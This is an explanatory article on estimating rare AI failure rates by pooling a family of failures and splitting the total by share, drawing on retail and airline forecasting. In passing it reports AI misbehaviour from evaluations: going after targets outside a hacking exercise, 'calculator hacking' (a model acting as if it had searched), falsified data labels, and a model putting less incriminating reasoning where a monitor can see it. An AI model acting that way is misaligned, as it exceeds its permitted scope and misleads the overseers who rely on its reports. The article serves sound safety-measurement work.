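# Estimating the rates of rare AI failures by pooling related tasks and splitting the total by share

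## Why is the rate of a rare AI failure hard to estimate, and what does pooling promise?

Developers test an AI model before release by running it on many tasks and counting its failures. This reveals common failures quickly, but a rare one may not appear at all. If the count is zero, developers can't tell whether the failure occurs once in ten thousand runs, once in ten million, or never.

Retailers and airlines have a similar difficulty forecasting sales for a new product or route, which has little or no sales history. They often forecast the total for a larger group instead, then give each member a fraction of it, called its share. Forecasting research mostly calls this top-down forecasting, disaggregation or proration; a plainer name is aggregate-and-distribute. With AI, the group would be a family of related failures, and the member would be a failure that testers have seen a few times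 or never.

### Failures, exposure and rates

A failure mode is one specified way in which an AI system goes wrong, such as deleting data without permission. Exposure is the number of opportunities for it to happen, counted in units such as test runs, conversations with users, or miles driven. The rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure.

A failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing its unit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model in September, includes a test of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and read their users' email. OpenAI gave the agents 100 simulated inboxes, each with 500 messages, of which 166 were attacks. No attack succeeded. The exposure can be counted as either 100 inboxes or 16,600 attack emails. If an agent that has fallen for one attack is more likely to fall for the next in the same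 inbox, the emails are not independent trials, and the 100 inboxes are the safer count.

A failure rate also depends on the test conditions. For the same card, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put Astra through simulated hacking exercises. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out, a thirtyfold drop.

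If every run has the same small chance of failure, independently of the others, the number of failures very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With a rate of λ per run, the chance of exactly k failures in n runs is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

If a failure occurs at rate λ per run, the expected count in n runs and its variance are both λn. The typical error of the count is therefore √(λn), and the relative error is 1/√(λn), which is 50% when the expected count is 4 and 10% when it is 100. To estimate a rate to within 10%, a tester needs enough runs to expect about 100 failures. That takes 100,000 runs if the failure occurs once in a thousand runs, and ten million if it occurs once in a hundred thousand.

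Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ran into this problem with a small open model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it further to write code that compares two secret codes without its running time revealing anything about them, then counted how often it still wrote an insecure comparison. A test of two thousand runs typically found no failures in either the original or the retrained model, so it could not show whether the training had helped. Direct counting took a few hundred thousand runs to show that it had.

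### What a count of zero establishes

"Zero is not a rate", as Reichherzer and colleagues put it, but it does set a limit on the rate. Suppose that each run fails with probability p. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n, which for small p is close to e^(−np). The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would turn up only one time in twenty:

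e^(−np) = 0.05

np = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for samples larger than 30, to surgeons who read reports of zero complications. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a complication can rule out a risk above 3% with 95% confidence, but can't rule out a lower risk. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out for small early trials, other confidence levels need different multipliers: 2.3 for 90% and 4.6 for 99%.

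The rule of three also gives the minimum amount of testing needed to show that a failure rate is below a given limit. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) imagines a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. The company must drive at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that its car is safe enough. For 95% confidence, by the rule of three, it must drive 300 million miles without an at-fault accident.

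OpenAI's card contains several zeros with a stated number of runs, and the rule turns each into a bound.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Runs, none with a failure | 95% upper bound per 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading hints to an always-on agent | 151 | about 2,000 |
| Falsified data labels, after a prompt explained the harm | 20,000 | 15 |
| Most severe class of misbehaviour, simulated coding work | 54,218 | 5.5 |

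The card reports the first of these as 0.00%. With 151 tasks, the smallest possible nonzero result is 0.66%, so the two decimal places add no information. Readers can't work out an upper bound on the true rate from a result of 0.0% unless they also know the number of runs.

Another set of results in the card suggests that a failure can have a measured rate of zero even when its true rate is higher. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplace software, with and without a policy on when the model should ask for approval. The rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it. A cautious policy could conceivably cause disruptions, but it is more likely that the true rate was above zero in both conditions and only one of the samples happened to include a case.

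The bound also assumes that someone would have noticed a failure. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the search for harm was, how many patients took part and for how long. How thorough the search was also matters for the last row of the table, where an automated monitor looked for the most severe class of misbehaviour by judging the model's written reasoning. OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in that reasoning. OpenAI also warns against assuming that its zeros hold in other settings. Astra never attacked the decoy services planted by testers in one set of hacking problems, where its predecessor had done so 55.4% of the time, but the test covered only two such services.

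Using the upper bound as the rate to be cautious may mislead when the number enters a further calculation, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Suppose that a model fails 40 times in 20,000 runs, and that there are 100 failure modes. Forty failures can belong to at most 40 modes, so at least 60 modes have a count of zero and an upper bound of 15 in 100,000. Those 60 bounds add up to 900 in 100,000, but the rate for all failures together is 200 in 100,000. A similar problem occurs in drug regulation, where guidance directs companies to use the rule of three to assign a frequency to a side effect that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can overstate how common the effect is.

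Another convention replaces the zero with a small positive number. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, add half a failure to the count and one run to the exposure. Zero failures in 20,000 runs then gives an estimated rate of about 2.5 in 100,000, and zero in 200,000 runs gives about 0.25 in 100,000. This avoids the arithmetic problems that a zero causes, but when there are no failures, the estimate depends entirely on the number of runs.

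### Splitting the total

Aggregate-and-distribute brings in evidence from outside the test. It has three steps:

1. Count the failures of every mode in the family, over all runs.
2. Divide by the exposure, which gives the family's rate.
3. Multiply by the share of the failure mode in question.

Suppose the family produces K failures in n runs, and m of the M failures in another dataset were of the mode we want to measure. The estimated rate of that mode in the family is then (K/n) × (m/M).

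The model that fails 40 times in 20,000 runs has a failure rate of 200 in 100,000. Its developer wants to know how often it will delete data without permission. In the logs of earlier models, 5 of 500 failures were unauthorized deletions, so their share is 1%. The pooled estimate of the deletion rate is therefore 1% of 200, or 2 in 100,000 runs.

If the true rate is 2 in 100,000, the developer should expect a direct count to find 0.4 deletions in 20,000 runs. The chance of seeing none is e^(−0.4), or 67%, and the rule of three would then give an upper bound of 15 in 100,000. A single deletion would put the estimate at 5 in 100,000, and each further deletion would add another 5, so this test could never give an estimate of 2 in 100,000. The developer would need 250,000 runs to expect even five deletions. Splitting the total gives an estimate immediately, but it is much less precise than it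 looks because the share is based on only five past cases.

The figure is reliable only if the total is well measured and the share is the same for the model under test as in the data it came from. Measuring the total well requires runs that resemble the use that matters and graders that catch the failures. If the developer has trained the new model specifically to ask before deleting, deletions may have fallen much faster than other failures, and the 1% share would be too high. The 20,000 runs would provide little evidence of this, because zero deletions is the most likely result either way.

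Uesato and colleagues relied on a similar assumption. One of their systems, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand, fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely for them to learn from its falls which starting positions were dangerous. They learned this instead from earlier versions of the same system, which fell more often and, they assumed, in related ways. In the simplest version of their argument, the chance of failure is g(x) × h(θ), where g depends only on the situation x and h only on the system θ. The pattern g corresponds to the shares here, and h to the total. However, they used the learned pattern to decide which situations to test, ran the finished system on those, and corrected mathematically for the choice. An inaccurate pattern therefore required more runs but did not bias the answer. In aggregate-and-distribute, an error in the share changes the estimate by the same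 factor, so a share that is three times too high gives a rate that is three times too high.

### Estimating a rate and forecasting one

More runs of a fixed model under fixed conditions give a more precise estimate of its failure rate. But a forecast concerns a future model or deployment, and testing the current one cannot eliminate uncertainty about how the next will differ.

The data-deletion example combines a measurement with a forecast. The developer measures the total on the new model but takes the share from earlier models. Using that share amounts to a forecast, even though the new model already exists and anyone with enough money could run it 250,000 times. For next year's deployment, the developer would have to forecast the total as well, because users will bring different tasks from the ones in the test.

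Williams and colleagues at OpenAI checked forecasts of this kind against what happened. They took real conversations with one model, had its successor write the next reply, and counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. After release, they measured the same categories in ordinary use. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's, but they were better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by half or more. The largest miss was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The sample from ordinary use held about 700,000 conversations, far too many for chance in that sample to explain the gap. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences between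 the simulated environment and the real one.

They forecast each category separately, and no published study appears to have tried the three steps of aggregate-and-distribute on AI failures. Their figures do allow a rough test of splitting a total by share. The rates of eleven kinds of disallowed or sensitive content add up to 242 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 312 for GPT-5.4. If a forecaster had known the new total exactly and split it by the old shares, nine of the eleven forecasts would have been within a factor of two of the actual rate. Repeating the old rates would have put eight within that range, so even a perfect total would have helped little. The worst miss would have been for extremist content, the rarest of the eleven under the old model. The forecast would have been 1.2 per 100,000, using a share based on a handful of cases, and the actual rate was 4.6.

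## How do retailers and airlines forecast series with little history, and how well does it work?

A retailer's stores need forecasts for individual products, its warehouses for all the stores they supply, and its finance department for the whole company. Forecasts made separately for each level usually don't add up the way past sales do. Splitting a single forecast of the total by share makes them add up, as the textbook chapter *Forecasting hierarchies* explains. It also saves work, which is the main reason Gross and Sohl (1990), in *Disaggregation Methods to Expedite Product Line Forecasting*, studied ways of splitting a product line's forecast. Neither advantage has much to do with rare sales, so the method's popularity is weak evidence that it works well for them.

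### Splitting a small category

Suppose that a shop sells three teas and has three months of sales, in packets:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | All three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 30 | 90 | 60 | 180 |
| Mint | 18 | 60 | 39 | 117 |
| Nettle | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 100 | 300 |

The shop expects to sell 120 packets of tea next month and needs each tea's share to divide that total among the teas. OTexts' *Single level approaches*, part of an online forecasting textbook, gives three formulas for these shares. Below, y(j,t) is the sales of product j in month t, y(t) is total sales that month, and T is the number of months.

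The average of historical proportions is

p(j) = (1/T) × Σ [y(j,t) / y(t)]

Nettle tea had 4% of sales in the first month, 0% in the second and 1% in the third. Its average share is 1.67%, and the forecast is 2 packets.

The proportion of historical averages is

p(j) = [Σ y(j,t) / T] / [Σ y(t) / T]

The two Ts cancel, which leaves 3 packets out of 300, or 1%. The forecast is now 1.2 packets. We used the same formula in the earlier data-deletion example when we divided 5 past deletions by 500 past failures.

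For green tea, both formulas give 72 packets. For nettle tea, one forecast is two-thirds higher than the other, although both use the same three packets. The first formula weights every month equally, so the two packets sold in the quiet first month have a large effect on its forecast, while the second weights every packet equally. The first formula also divides by zero if the whole category sells nothing in some month.

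The third kind of share, the forecast proportion, allows for change. The shop first makes a separate forecast for each tea, ŷ(j), and then calculates

p(j) = ŷ(j) / Σ ŷ(i)

where the sum runs over all the teas. Say that mint is becoming more popular, and the separate forecasts are 52 for green, 43.2 for mint and 0.8 for nettle. They add up to 96, not 120, so the shop multiplies each by 120/96 and gets 65, 54 and 1. With more levels, it would repeat the calculation at each level and multiply the shares: the share of herbal tea in all tea, times the share of nettle in herbal tea.

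According to OTexts, forecast proportions tend to work better than the two historical kinds, which ignore changes in the shares. But forecast proportions require a sensible separate forecast for each product, which isn't available for products that rarely sell.

If nettle tea had never sold, both historical formulas would give it a share of zero. The third would too, because any ordinary forecast from a run of zeros is zero. The shop would have to borrow a share from elsewhere, such as a similar tea in another shop. Borrowing a share works well when the shares hardly depend on the product. *Forecasting hierarchies* gives the example of shoe sizes, whose distribution changes little over time. A retailer can forecast a shoe's total sales and split them by size using the size distribution of other shoes.

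### Using the group for part of the forecast

In bottom-up forecasting, the shop would keep the three separate forecasts and add them up to get 96 for the category. An error in one product's forecast then affects only that product and the totals that include it, whereas an error in the total of a top-down forecast affects every product.

Middle-out forecasting starts at a level between the total and the individual products. The shop could forecast herbal teas as a group, split that forecast between mint and nettle, and add it to the forecast for green tea to get the total. The choice of groups matters, but companies usually set up their product hierarchies for purposes other than forecasting. *Forecasting hierarchies* describes retailers that file similar apples in different places because they come from different suppliers. Organic and conventional bananas probably have the same seasonal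 pattern, so a forecaster would want them close together, but a retailer may first separate all organic fruit from all conventional fruit.

A forecaster can also take just the seasonal pattern from the group. If a category sells 1.5 times its monthly average in December, the forecaster multiplies each product's own average by 1.5. A product that sells one packet in a typical month gets a December forecast of 1.5 packets, even if its history is too short to show a seasonal pattern. *How to use aggregation and combined forecasting to improve seasonal demand forecasts* used sales data from two Dutch wholesalers to test methods that rely on group-level demand. The average reduction in mean squared error was three times as large as earlier studies had reported.

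Grouping over time is another option for products with intermittent demand, meaning sales with many zeros in between. The best-known method is the aggregate–disaggregate intermittent demand approach, or ADIDA:

1. Choose a length of time, often the average gap between sales.
2. Add up the sales within each period of that length.
3. Forecast the next period's total from the earlier totals, typically with exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent periods count for more.
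4. Divide the forecast evenly over the days in the period.

Suppose a product sells 4 units in 40 days. The daily record is nearly all zeros, but sales in ten-day periods might be 1, 0, 2 and 1. Their simple average is 1 per period, or 0.1 per day, the same as dividing 4 by 40. So if the rate is constant, ADIDA adds nothing to a plain count. It can help when the rate changes, because daily zeros make a change hard to follow. Similarly, merging weekly batches of AI tests into monthly ones would not reveal any failures that the weekly batches had missed.

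### Why most airline bookings are zero

Airlines divide their demand even more finely than retailers do. In *Tips and recommendations to help airlines forecast the unforecastable* (Bacon), an industry consultant with 25 years in the business describes airlines that forecast 15 price levels for each of 20 or more pairs of origin and destination, or at least 300 forecasts per flight. There are so many pairs because many passengers connect to or from other flights. A plane with 180 seats can have bookings in at most 180 of these 300 categories, so at least 120 must be empty even if the flight is full.

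High fares are especially hard to forecast because demand for them on a given flight is often zero but can reach five or ten when there is an important conference. Airlines respond by forecasting larger groups. They may forecast fares of $100 to $150 together instead of $100 to $120, or treat all connecting passengers on a flight as one group. If the group averages 4 bookings per flight and one itinerary has made up 5% of the group's past bookings, the forecast for that itinerary is 0.2 bookings per flight. Bacon worked with one airline that concluded its very detailed forecasts were adding significant error, and the recommendation was to group more. This is only an anecdote, since he gives no error figures.

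Grouping doesn't help with bookings that come in large blocks. A tour group of 25 needs 25 seats if it comes and none if it doesn't. Bacon's probability-weighted average of 3.5 seats matches neither outcome. Most airlines therefore leave such groups out of the ordinary forecast and add them as the bookings come in.

A zero in the booking record may also mean that the airline wasn't selling the fare. Airlines offer the same seat at several prices and close the cheaper ones when they expect enough customers to pay more. Once an airline closes the $100 fare, its bookings stay at zero however many people would have paid $100. Some of those people buy the next fare up instead. A forecaster who calculates shares from the raw bookings will thus underestimate demand for the cheap fares and overestimate it for the ones above them.

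One remedy is to count bookings per day the fare was open. If a fare was on sale for 10 of the 40 days before departure and had 5 bookings, its rate is 0.5 per open day, rather than 0.125 per day over all 40. This still assumes that demand would have been the same on the closed days, which is doubtful because holidaymakers tend to book early and business travellers late. In failure-rate terms, a closed fare has no exposure. An AI agent without permission to delete files will also have zero deletions, but its runs don't belong in the denominator of a deletion rate.

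### How accurate are grouped forecasts?

Grouping tends to help with the total and with patterns the members share, but it does badly when the members change in different ways. *Forecasting hierarchies* demonstrates this with three simulated products, one with a rising trend, one with a seasonal pattern and one with no pattern. The table gives the average error size, in units per month, over a year the forecaster had not seen.

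| Method | Rising product | Seasonal product | Patternless product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 178 | 65 | 122 | 340 |
| Top-down, historical shares | 203 | 150 | 168 | 206 |
| Optimal reconciliation | 130 | 43 | 104 | 220 |

Top-down had the smallest error for the total and the largest for every product. The trend and the season were too faint in the total for the software to detect, so it forecast a flat line, which was then split into three flat lines. Bottom-up did poorly on the total partly because it overestimated how much the rising product would rise. *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (2010) proposes an alternative to both, optimal reconciliation, which forecasts every level and then adjusts all the forecasts, by a kind of regression, so that they add up. This method did best on all three products. This is a single constructed example, but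 it illustrates that a method can forecast the total well and the shares badly.

Evidence from real sales is more mixed. OTexts reports that the two historical share formulas performed well in Gross and Sohl's study, but that forecasts based on such shares tend to be less accurate than bottom-up forecasts at the lower levels.

In a much larger test, the 2020 M5 competition, 5,507 teams forecast Walmart's daily sales for 28 days. The data covered 3,049 products in ten US stores, or 30,490 combinations of product and store, many of which sold nothing on most days. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) also includes 24 standard methods for comparison. Some forecast Walmart's total sales and split them by each product's share in the last 28 days of the training data. Others forecast each product in each store and added up the results.

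Two of the standard methods, exponential smoothing and ARIMA, allow a direct comparison. ARIMA predicts a series from its own past values and past errors. In the table, a score of 1 means the forecast's error was as large as the typical error in the training data from assuming that each day's sales would equal the previous day's. Lower scores are better.

| Method | Total sales | Single products, all stores | Single products, one store | Average of 12 levels |
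|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, top-down | 0.470 | 1.029 | 0.915 | 0.720 |
| Smoothing, bottom-up | 0.426 | 1.012 | 0.915 | 0.671 |
| ARIMA, top-down | 0.615 | 1.027 | 0.910 | 0.796 |
| ARIMA, bottom-up | 0.829 | 1.048 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| Smoothing, top-down, with calendar data | 0.350 | 1.026 | 0.917 | 0.679 |
| ARIMA, top-down, with calendar data | 0.374 | 1.019 | 0.912 | 0.691 |

Overall, bottom-up forecasts were more accurate with smoothing and top-down forecasts with ARIMA, so the choice of forecasting method mattered as much as the direction. At the lowest level, a single product in one store, the two directions were almost equally accurate. Averaging the top-down and bottom-up smoothing forecasts was slightly more accurate at that level than using either alone, with a score of 0.905.

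The last two rows are the most informative about forecasting rare events from a good total. They use the same top-down procedure but add information about special events and the days on which states allow purchases with food assistance benefits. The added information cut ARIMA's error in the total by 39%, from 0.615 to 0.374, but didn't reduce the error for single products in one store. Similarly, for the OpenAI content categories in the previous section, even a perfect total would have improved few of the individual forecasts.

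However, these scores are a poor guide to whether a rate is right. Suppose a product sells 0.1 units a day on average, with Poisson variation. A forecaster who predicts 0.1 every day has a mean squared error of 0.1, all of it due to chance. One who predicts 0.2, twice the true rate, has a mean squared error of 0.1 + 0.1², or 0.11. The M5 score takes the square root, which makes the second forecaster's error only about 5% larger. Two methods can therefore have nearly equal scores for slow products even if one has the rates badly wrong. Makridakis and colleagues also weighted each series by its sales in dollars, so the slowest products hardly affected the result.

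The same caution applies to ADIDA, which scored 0.922 for single products in one store, compared with 0.932 for simple smoothing without grouping over time. Averaged over all levels, ADIDA scored 0.955 and simple smoothing 0.969. The gain is small, but even a large improvement in the rates of slow products would look small on this measure.

Walmart may also be an unusually easy case. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that only 7.5% of the teams beat bottom-up smoothing, and suspects that this is because Walmart relies little on promotions. Most retailers do rely on promotions, which can multiply one product's sales while leaving sales of neighbouring products unchanged or taking customers from them. Fixed shares would presumably do worse for those retailers.

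Splitting has a better record when it divides a year's sales among months. Taylor (2011), in *Multi-item Sales Forecasting with Total and Split Exponential Smoothing*, tested this on 1,849 titles from a publishing company. The method keeps running estimates of each title's yearly total and each month's share, then multiplies the two. It was the most accurate of the methods he compared at horizons from 1 to 18 months. It did slightly better when all titles shared the same two smoothing parameters than when he fitted them to each title separately. But every title had at least 54 months of data, and sales volumes were not low. The result therefore supports splitting when there is plenty of history for estimating the shares, which is not the case for rare failures.

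### When past sales give unusable shares

For *Demand forecasting for companies with many branches, low sales numbers per product*, Kurz and Rambau (2008) worked with a fashion discounter that had more than 1,000 branches. The company's buyers decided how many of a new garment to order in total, and the researchers doubted that software could do that better. They wanted to improve how the company divided the order among its branches. Each garment was sold for only one season, and a branch usually received one to six pieces in each size, with no replenishment.

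To estimate demand from each branch's share of past sales, Kurz and Rambau had to decide how long after a garment's launch to count. After a few days, most branches had sold very little. Later, popular garments had sold out in some branches, and the company cut prices until everything was gone. By the end, each branch had sold exactly what the company had sent it, so its share of sales, like the bookings for a closed fare, reflected what had been available. That share equaled the branch's share of deliveries and contained no information about demand.

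They then tested whether any counting day would work. They randomly divided the past garments into two halves, calculated the branch shares from each half, and added up the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. If the shares measured something lasting about the branches, the two halves should have roughly agreed. They compared this total with the gap between the estimated shares and the company's actual deliveries. The disagreement between the halves was at least as large as that gap on every one of the first 60 days, so any correction to the deliveries would have been no larger than the noise in the shares. The company had many sales in total, but they were spread over so many branches and garments that the shares were unusable.

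Kurz and Rambau settled for a less ambitious measure. For each garment, they ranked the branches by how soon they sold out. A branch in the first third got a winning point and a branch in the last third a losing point. With W winning points and L losing points, the branch's index is

(W + C) / (L + C)

where C is a positive constant that prevents division by zero and reduces the influence of small counts, much as the half failure that Williams and colleagues add to their counts does. The index was far more stable when the researchers recalculated it on different samples of garments. It can't tell the company what share a branch should have, only whether the branch has been getting too little or too much. The company could then adjust deliveries a little each season, although Kurz and Rambau left the test of this in practice to later work.

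### Choosing what to pool

A forecaster can let products share some estimates and keep others separate. *Data Aggregation and Demand Prediction* (Cohen, Zhang and Jiao, 2022) describes a procedure for making this choice for each influence on sales, such as price or season. It first fits a separate model to every product, then uses statistical tests to check whether the estimated effect of, say, price differs between products. If nearly all the products look alike in this respect, they share one estimate for the whole department. If few do, each keeps its own. In between, the procedure sorts the products into clusters, each with its own estimate.

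The researchers tested the procedure on three years of weekly online sales from three departments of a large retailer, with 125 to 147 products in each. It predicted sales better than all 15 alternatives in every department. It pooled the effect of promotions in all three departments and kept the effect of price separate for each product. It pooled all the monthly seasonal effects in two departments and 7 of 11 in the third. The seasonal result agrees with the common practice of taking the seasonal pattern from the group.

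Cohen and colleagues used simulated data to measure how much harm the wrong kind of pooling can do. They generated sales for 100 products with 20 observations each. On average, two-thirds of the influences on sales had the same effect on every product. They scored models by R², the fraction of the variation in new data that a model predicts.

| Method | Average R² |
|---|---|
| Selective pooling | 0.876 |
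| A separate model for each product | 0.825 |
| Complete pooling | 0.403 |

Complete pooling did by far the worst because it treated every influence as the same for all products, when only most of them were. Splitting a total by share is less crude, because it lets products differ in size, but fixed shares still force them all to rise and fall together.

This simulation favoured the procedure because the data had the structure it looks for. The procedure is mathematically guaranteed to find the right groups only in large samples. With very few events, a test will rarely find a significant difference between two products even if one exists, so the procedure will tend to pool them. For AI failures that testers have seen once or never, almost every comparison would have this result. The procedure would then pool nearly all of the failures, and nobody could check whether that was justified.

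### Products with no sales in a year

In their review *Retail forecasting*, Fildes, Ma and Kolassa (2018) concluded that pooling data across products is often appropriate, but that its success depends on the data and on whether common factors drive the sales. They found only limited evidence on how well any method works for new products.

Recent work on sparse sales has mostly replaced fixed shares with large models that learn from many products at once. Kamarthi, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Scale Hierarchical Industrial Demand Time-Series Forecasting incorporating Sparsity*, built one for a chemical manufacturer with more than ten thousand products. It treats sparse series as Poisson counts and the others as normally distributed, and during training it penalises forecasts that don't add up across levels. They report that accuracy improved by 8.5% overall and by 23% for the sparse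 series. Pooling did help the sparse series here, but in a model that also used each series' own history.

Amazon has a more extreme version of the problem. *SPADE-S* (Wolff, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the company's datasets, with about 700 million product listings, of which 63.7% had sold nothing in the past year. In another, which divides demand by region, 90% of about 100 million series had no sales in the past year. Amazon's researchers found that their existing models favoured products with high sales, because a 10% error on a popular product adds far more to the total error than a 10% error on a slow one. They therefore gave established products with no sales in a year their own branch of the model, with a simpler formula for the range of possible demand.

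They measured the result with a penalty that counts a forecast that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This suits a retailer that wants enough stock to cover demand nine times out of ten. For products with no sales in a year, the penalty was 10.05% lower than with an earlier Amazon model in the first dataset, but 0.20% higher in the second, where such products were most common. In a third dataset, of sales in physical stores, it was 0.27% higher. None of these comparisons was with a split by share.

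For these products, the model always gives a median forecast of zero. That is reasonable for a retailer, since a product that sold nothing last year will most likely sell nothing next week. But it doesn't help estimate the rate of a rare AI failure, because a median of zero is equally correct whether the failure occurs once in a thousand runs or once in a million.

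## What does splitting a total by share add to the raw count?

Splitting a total by share adds nothing if the share and the total come from the same data. Suppose a test finds Y failures, and y of them are of the mode in question. The mode's share is y/Y, and multiplying it by the total gives

(y/Y) × Y = y

which is the count the tester started with. In the earlier example, a model failed 40 times in 20,000 runs. If none of the 40 failures was a deletion, the share is 0/40 and the estimated deletion rate is zero, exactly as it was before the split.

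The tea shop's figures work the same way. The shop sold 3 packets of nettle tea in 3 months, an average of 1 a month. Multiplying nettle tea's 1% share by the average monthly total of 100 packets also gives 1. The shop's forecast of 1.2 packets was higher only because it expected total monthly sales to rise from 100 to 120.

OTexts describes top-down forecasts as "useful with low count data". If so, they must use something that is missing from the member's own count. The three candidates are a trend or seasonal pattern in the total, a share taken from other data or a longer period, and a smoothed share.

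### Where new evidence can come in

A trend may be clear in a family's total but invisible in the count for a single member. Suppose a family's failure rate halves between two versions of a model, from 400 to 200 in 100,000 runs. A developer can then halve the estimate for deletions too, even though deletion counts of 1 and 0 are too small to show a change. This improves on the raw count if deletions fell in proportion to the other failures.

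Babai, Boylan and Rostami-Tabar's 2022 research review, *Demand Forecasting in Supply Chains*, describes a 2007 study by Chen and Boylan on when to forecast a product's sales using its group's seasonal pattern. The study compared how much product and group sales vary relative to their averages, once the seasonal pattern is removed. If the product varies more, the group's pattern gives the better forecast. Noisy products "borrow strength" from the others, but steadier ones may "borrow weakness", even when all of them have the same true pattern. The count of a rare failure is almost always noisier than the count for its family, so using the family's pattern should improve its estimate.

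The share can also come from a longer history or another dataset, as when the developer took the share of deletions from the logs of earlier models. This is the only one of the three that adds more cases of the failure itself.

Smoothing changes the share without any new data. If the family has 100 failure modes, the developer can add half a failure to each mode's count, which raises the total from 40 to 90. A mode with a count of zero then has a share of 0.5/90, or 0.56%, and a rate of 1.1 in 100,000. The 100 rates still add up to the measured 200 in 100,000. If the developer adds the half failures without rescaling, as Williams and colleagues do for their categories, the rates add up to about 450 in 100,000.

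But half a failure is an arbitrary amount to add. Adding a tenth of a failure to each mode gives unseen modes a rate of 0.4 in 100,000, and adding a whole failure gives them 1.4 in 100,000. A defensible amount has to come from evidence about how much failure modes differ.

### How precise is a borrowed share?

K is the expected number of failures in the test, and M is the number of failures in the older dataset. The failure mode makes up a fraction p of failures in both. The estimate is the measured total times the measured share. These two are independent, so we can work out the estimate's error from theirs.

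The relative variance is the easiest measure to use. It is the variance divided by the square of the mean, and its square root is the relative error.

1. The total is a Poisson count with mean K and variance K. Its relative variance is a = K/K² = 1/K.
2. The share is the fraction of M failures that were of this mode. Its variance is p(1 − p)/M, and dividing by p² gives b = (1 − p)/(Mp).
3. For independent quantities, the average of the squared product is the product of the average squares. In relative terms these are 1 + a and 1 + b, so the relative variance of the estimate is (1 + a)(1 + b) − 1 = a + b + ab.

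In the example, K is 40, M is 500 and p is 1%, so a = 0.025 and b = 0.198. The total relative variance is about 0.23, which gives a relative error of 48%. A direct count with 0.4 expected deletions has a relative variance of 1/0.4, or 2.5, and a relative error of 158%. The developer would need about 220,000 runs, eleven times as many, to match the split's relative error by counting alone.

Nearly all of the remaining error comes from b, which is close to 1/5 because Mp, the expected number of deletions in the old logs, is 5. Further testing of the new model shrinks only a. With unlimited runs the total would be exact, but the relative error of the deletion rate would still be 44%. To get it down to 10%, the developer would need about 100 past deletions, which means logs with 10,000 failures. A direct count also needs about 100 cases, but splitting lets the developer find them in old logs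 instead of new runs.

The formula also shows when splitting is worth doing. Setting a + b + ab below the direct count's 1/(Kp) and simplifying leaves a short condition:

M > K + 1

If the shares really are the same in the older dataset and the test, the split is more precise than the raw count whenever the number of failures in the older dataset exceeds the number expected in the test by more than one. This condition doesn't depend on how rare the failure mode is. With 500 old failures, the split is therefore more precise until the developer has done about 250,000 runs.

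The 48% assumes that the five past deletions were independent. If one faulty script caused four of them, the logs contain closer to two independent events than five. The 48% also treats 5 as the true expected number, when it is only the number that happened to occur. The usual 95% interval for a count of five runs from 1.6 to 11.7, so even if the total is exact, the deletion rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.7 in 100,000.

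If the logs held no deletions, the split would again give an estimate of zero. The rule of three would put the share below 3/500, or 0.6%, and the rate below 1.2 in 100,000. This bound is far tighter than the 15 in 100,000 from the test alone, but it depends entirely on the old share applying to the new model.

### What if the share is wrong?

Suppose now that deletions make up a different fraction of the new model's failures than of the old ones. Let c be the old share divided by the true one. The estimate is then off by a factor of c on average, and its squared error relative to the true rate is

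c² × 0.23 + (c − 1)²

The first part is chance variation, and the second is bias, which stays the same however much data the developer collects. The table compares the split with a direct count when the estimate from the old logs is 1% and the test has 20,000 runs.

| True share of deletions | True rate per 100,000 runs | Squared error, split | Squared error, direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 0.67 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
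| 1% | 2 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| 3% | 6 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The split has the smaller error in every row, even when the share is wrong by a factor of three, because a direct count is very inaccurate with so few runs. But when the share is wrong, a direct count becomes more accurate at about 36,000 runs if the true share is 3% and about 25,000 if it is 0.33%, compared with 250,000 when the share is right. A developer who can double the size of the test may do better without the split, unless there is good reason to trust the share.

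Some forecasting researchers have gone further and argued that splitting always introduces bias. A forecast is unbiased if its errors average out to zero. Hyndman and co-authors, in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series*, derived a condition for keeping forecasts unbiased when they are combined or split:

SPS = S

Here P is the rule that turns the forecasts for all levels into forecasts for the individual members, and S adds up the members to give every level. Suppose that two members truly average 97 and 3, which S adds to get a total of 100. A bottom-up rule passes because it keeps the 97 and the 3. A top-down rule with shares of 99% and 1% fails because it keeps only the total and splits it into 99 and 1. Any fixed shares will fail for some pair of averages, and Hyndman and co-authors concluded that top-down forecasting "can never give unbiased forecasts", even when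 the forecast of the total is unbiased.

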